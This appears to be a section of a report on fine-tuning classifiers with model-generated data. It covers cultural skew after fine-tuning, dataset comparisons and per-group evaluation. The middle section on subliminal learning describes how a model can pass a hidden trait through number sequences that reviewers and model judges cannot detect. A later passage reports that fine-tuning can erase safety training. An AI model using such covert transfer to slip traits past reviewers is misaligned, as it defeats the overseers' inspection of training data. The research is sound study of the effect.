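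### Fine-tuning as a cure for cultural bias

Fine-tuning on well-chosen data may not correct a skew that a model already has. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes a text-to-image model that was fine-tuned on a large, high-quality Chinese dataset but still tended to produce Western faces, streets and clothing. This happened even when the request was in Chinese, such as one for a street photograph of an elderly scavenger. The paper attributes the skew to the Western images that dominate the open datasets used in the model's earlier training.

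The published results include examples but no measured rate, so it isn't clear how much the fine-tuning helped. The model could learn from such data, however. After training in which photographs of one volunteer appeared about 4,500 times with Chinese captions, it could draw him recognisably when a Chinese prompt gave his name. It may be easier to add a particular subject than to change what the model produces when a prompt doesn't specify one.

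Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, measured the side effects of a targeted correction. They had models play 63 types of people from China, Slovakia and the United States and answer the survey question "How important is God in your life?" on a scale from 1 to 10. For each type, they compared the distribution of the model's answers with that of real survey answers. They used the same kind of distance as Occhipinti and colleagues, scaled so that 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible match.

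Bielik-11B, a Polish model, was worst at matching how five types of Americans answered religious questions. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned it on 1,180 examples of how those five types had answered non-religious questions. The mismatch then fell for all five, by an average of 16.8%, but results for the other 58 types of people varied by country.

| Types of people the training did not target | Average change in mismatch | Better | Worse |
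|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Chinese | +50.2% | 3 | 20 |
| 23 Slovak | −10.4% | 20 | 3 |
| 12 American | +6.3% | 6 | 6 |

Averaged over all 58, the change was small and not statistically significant. Fine-tuning moved the model's answers towards higher values for everyone. This improved the match for Slovaks, whose average answer is close to that of Americans, but not for Chinese respondents, more than half of whom had answered 1. Afterwards, the five worst matches were all with older Chinese people.

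The 50.2% figure sounds worse than the actual change because the model had matched Chinese respondents best to begin with. Its average mismatch with them rose from 0.173 to about 0.250, roughly the starting level for Slovak respondents. The study also covers only one question and three countries. But the correction used real survey answers, so a skew can move to another group even when the training data comes from people.

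The same method failed on Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model whose worst matches were Chinese. After fine-tuning on Chinese answers, it matched four of the five targeted types less well. If the site adds Nigerian examples because its model misjudges Nigerian messages, it needs to retest the model on Indian and American messages as well as Nigerian ones.

### Traits that reviewers can't see

Under some conditions, a model can pass on a trait through data that contains no visible sign of it. Researchers described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. In the standard demonstration, a model is instructed to love cats and then continues sequences of numbers. A program removes everything except the numbers. A second model trains on them and becomes more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a human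 reader or a model acting as a judge can find little or no trace of the trait in such data.

According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), subliminal learning is most consistent when the model that generated the data and the model fine-tuned on it started from the same base model, although recent work has found transfer between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

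Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is also an unstable way to transmit a trait. They found the effect when they fine-tuned open models with LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it, but the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. In one LoRA test, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 9% to 50%, but it was only 13% when they left out the opening instructions that had accompanied the training data.

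These experiments show that any review of the text can miss a preference that the trained model then picks up. Most of them involve a harmless preference that researchers planted on purpose, so they don't show that ordinary drafts carry hidden prejudices. The discussion site can lower the risk by fine-tuning a model from a different family than the one that wrote its drafts. It also has to test the trained model's behaviour, since inspecting the data more closely would not help.

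### Comparing training sets

The site can measure what its reviewers contribute by training the same model on three sets of 2,000 examples:

1. **Unchecked:** the model's drafts with the labels that the site requested.
2. **Checked:** the same drafts after review, with further checked drafts replacing any that the reviewers discarded.
3. **Human-written:** real messages from users, each with three blind labels.

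The test messages should all be real ones that the site set aside before drafting began, so that none was used as an example in a prompt. People should label them without seeing a model's suggestions, which can inflate a model's measured score. With 400 test messages each from India, Nigeria, the United States and elsewhere, the whole comparison would cost about $1,200 at the rates used earlier, not counting computing.

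To find out how the checking helped, the site could train another model on the drafts that survived review, using their original labels. If this model does as well as the one trained on the checked set, the gain came from discarding bad drafts. If it does no better than the unchecked model, the gain came mostly from correcting labels.

All three sets should contain the same share of offensive messages. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (Öhman and Koufakou, 2026) compared emotion classifiers trained on different datasets. On the same 2,765 texts, one flagged 71% as expressing fear and another only 8%, though they ranked the texts in a similar order. Across the paper's comparisons, about half of such mismatch came from how common each label was in the training data. Changing the threshold can correct much of the problem. Choosing thresholds on a separate sample from another dataset raised one classifier's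 average F1 on that dataset from 2% to 56%. The site should choose each model's threshold in the same way, using real messages outside the final test.

Anyone comparing datasets should also train a model on each one several times. Pecher and colleagues repeated every experiment 20 times and found that some runs did worse than random guessing, so a single run could make a good dataset look useless.

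Comparing sets of equal size shows whether checking improves an average example, but not whether it is worth the money. At WANLI's prices, checking 2,000 examples costs about $540, which would buy almost 300,000 unchecked drafts. The site could therefore add a much larger unchecked set to the comparison. It could also replace 50 or 100 of the unchecked drafts with human-written messages, since Ashok and May found that a similarly small share made a large difference.

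The results have to be reported separately for each group of users. Suppose the checked set raises accuracy by 4 points on Indian messages and 2 points on American ones, lowers it by 6 points on Nigerian ones, and makes no difference elsewhere. Weighted by the site's users, the overall gain is 0.8 points, a figure that would not show the harm to the quarter of users who are Nigerian.

A difference within one group can also be due to luck. The most sensitive test uses only the messages that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that, of the 400 Nigerian messages, only the checked model is right about 40 and only the unchecked model is right about 22. The checked model's lead is then 18 messages, or 4.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 8.3 points. This is good evidence that the checked model is better, but the size of the improvement is still uncertain.

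If the model will also write replies to users, the site needs to test those replies separately, and it can't assume that human-written training data is the safest. In one comparison in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), fine-tuning on human data raised the average harmfulness scores of two Llama models by 1.93 and 0.90 points, while generated data raised them by only 0.06 and 0.01. The paper suggests that human text changes a model more and so may erase more of its earlier safety training. But data generated by only a few small models also left most of the models trained on it easy to provoke into harmful answers.
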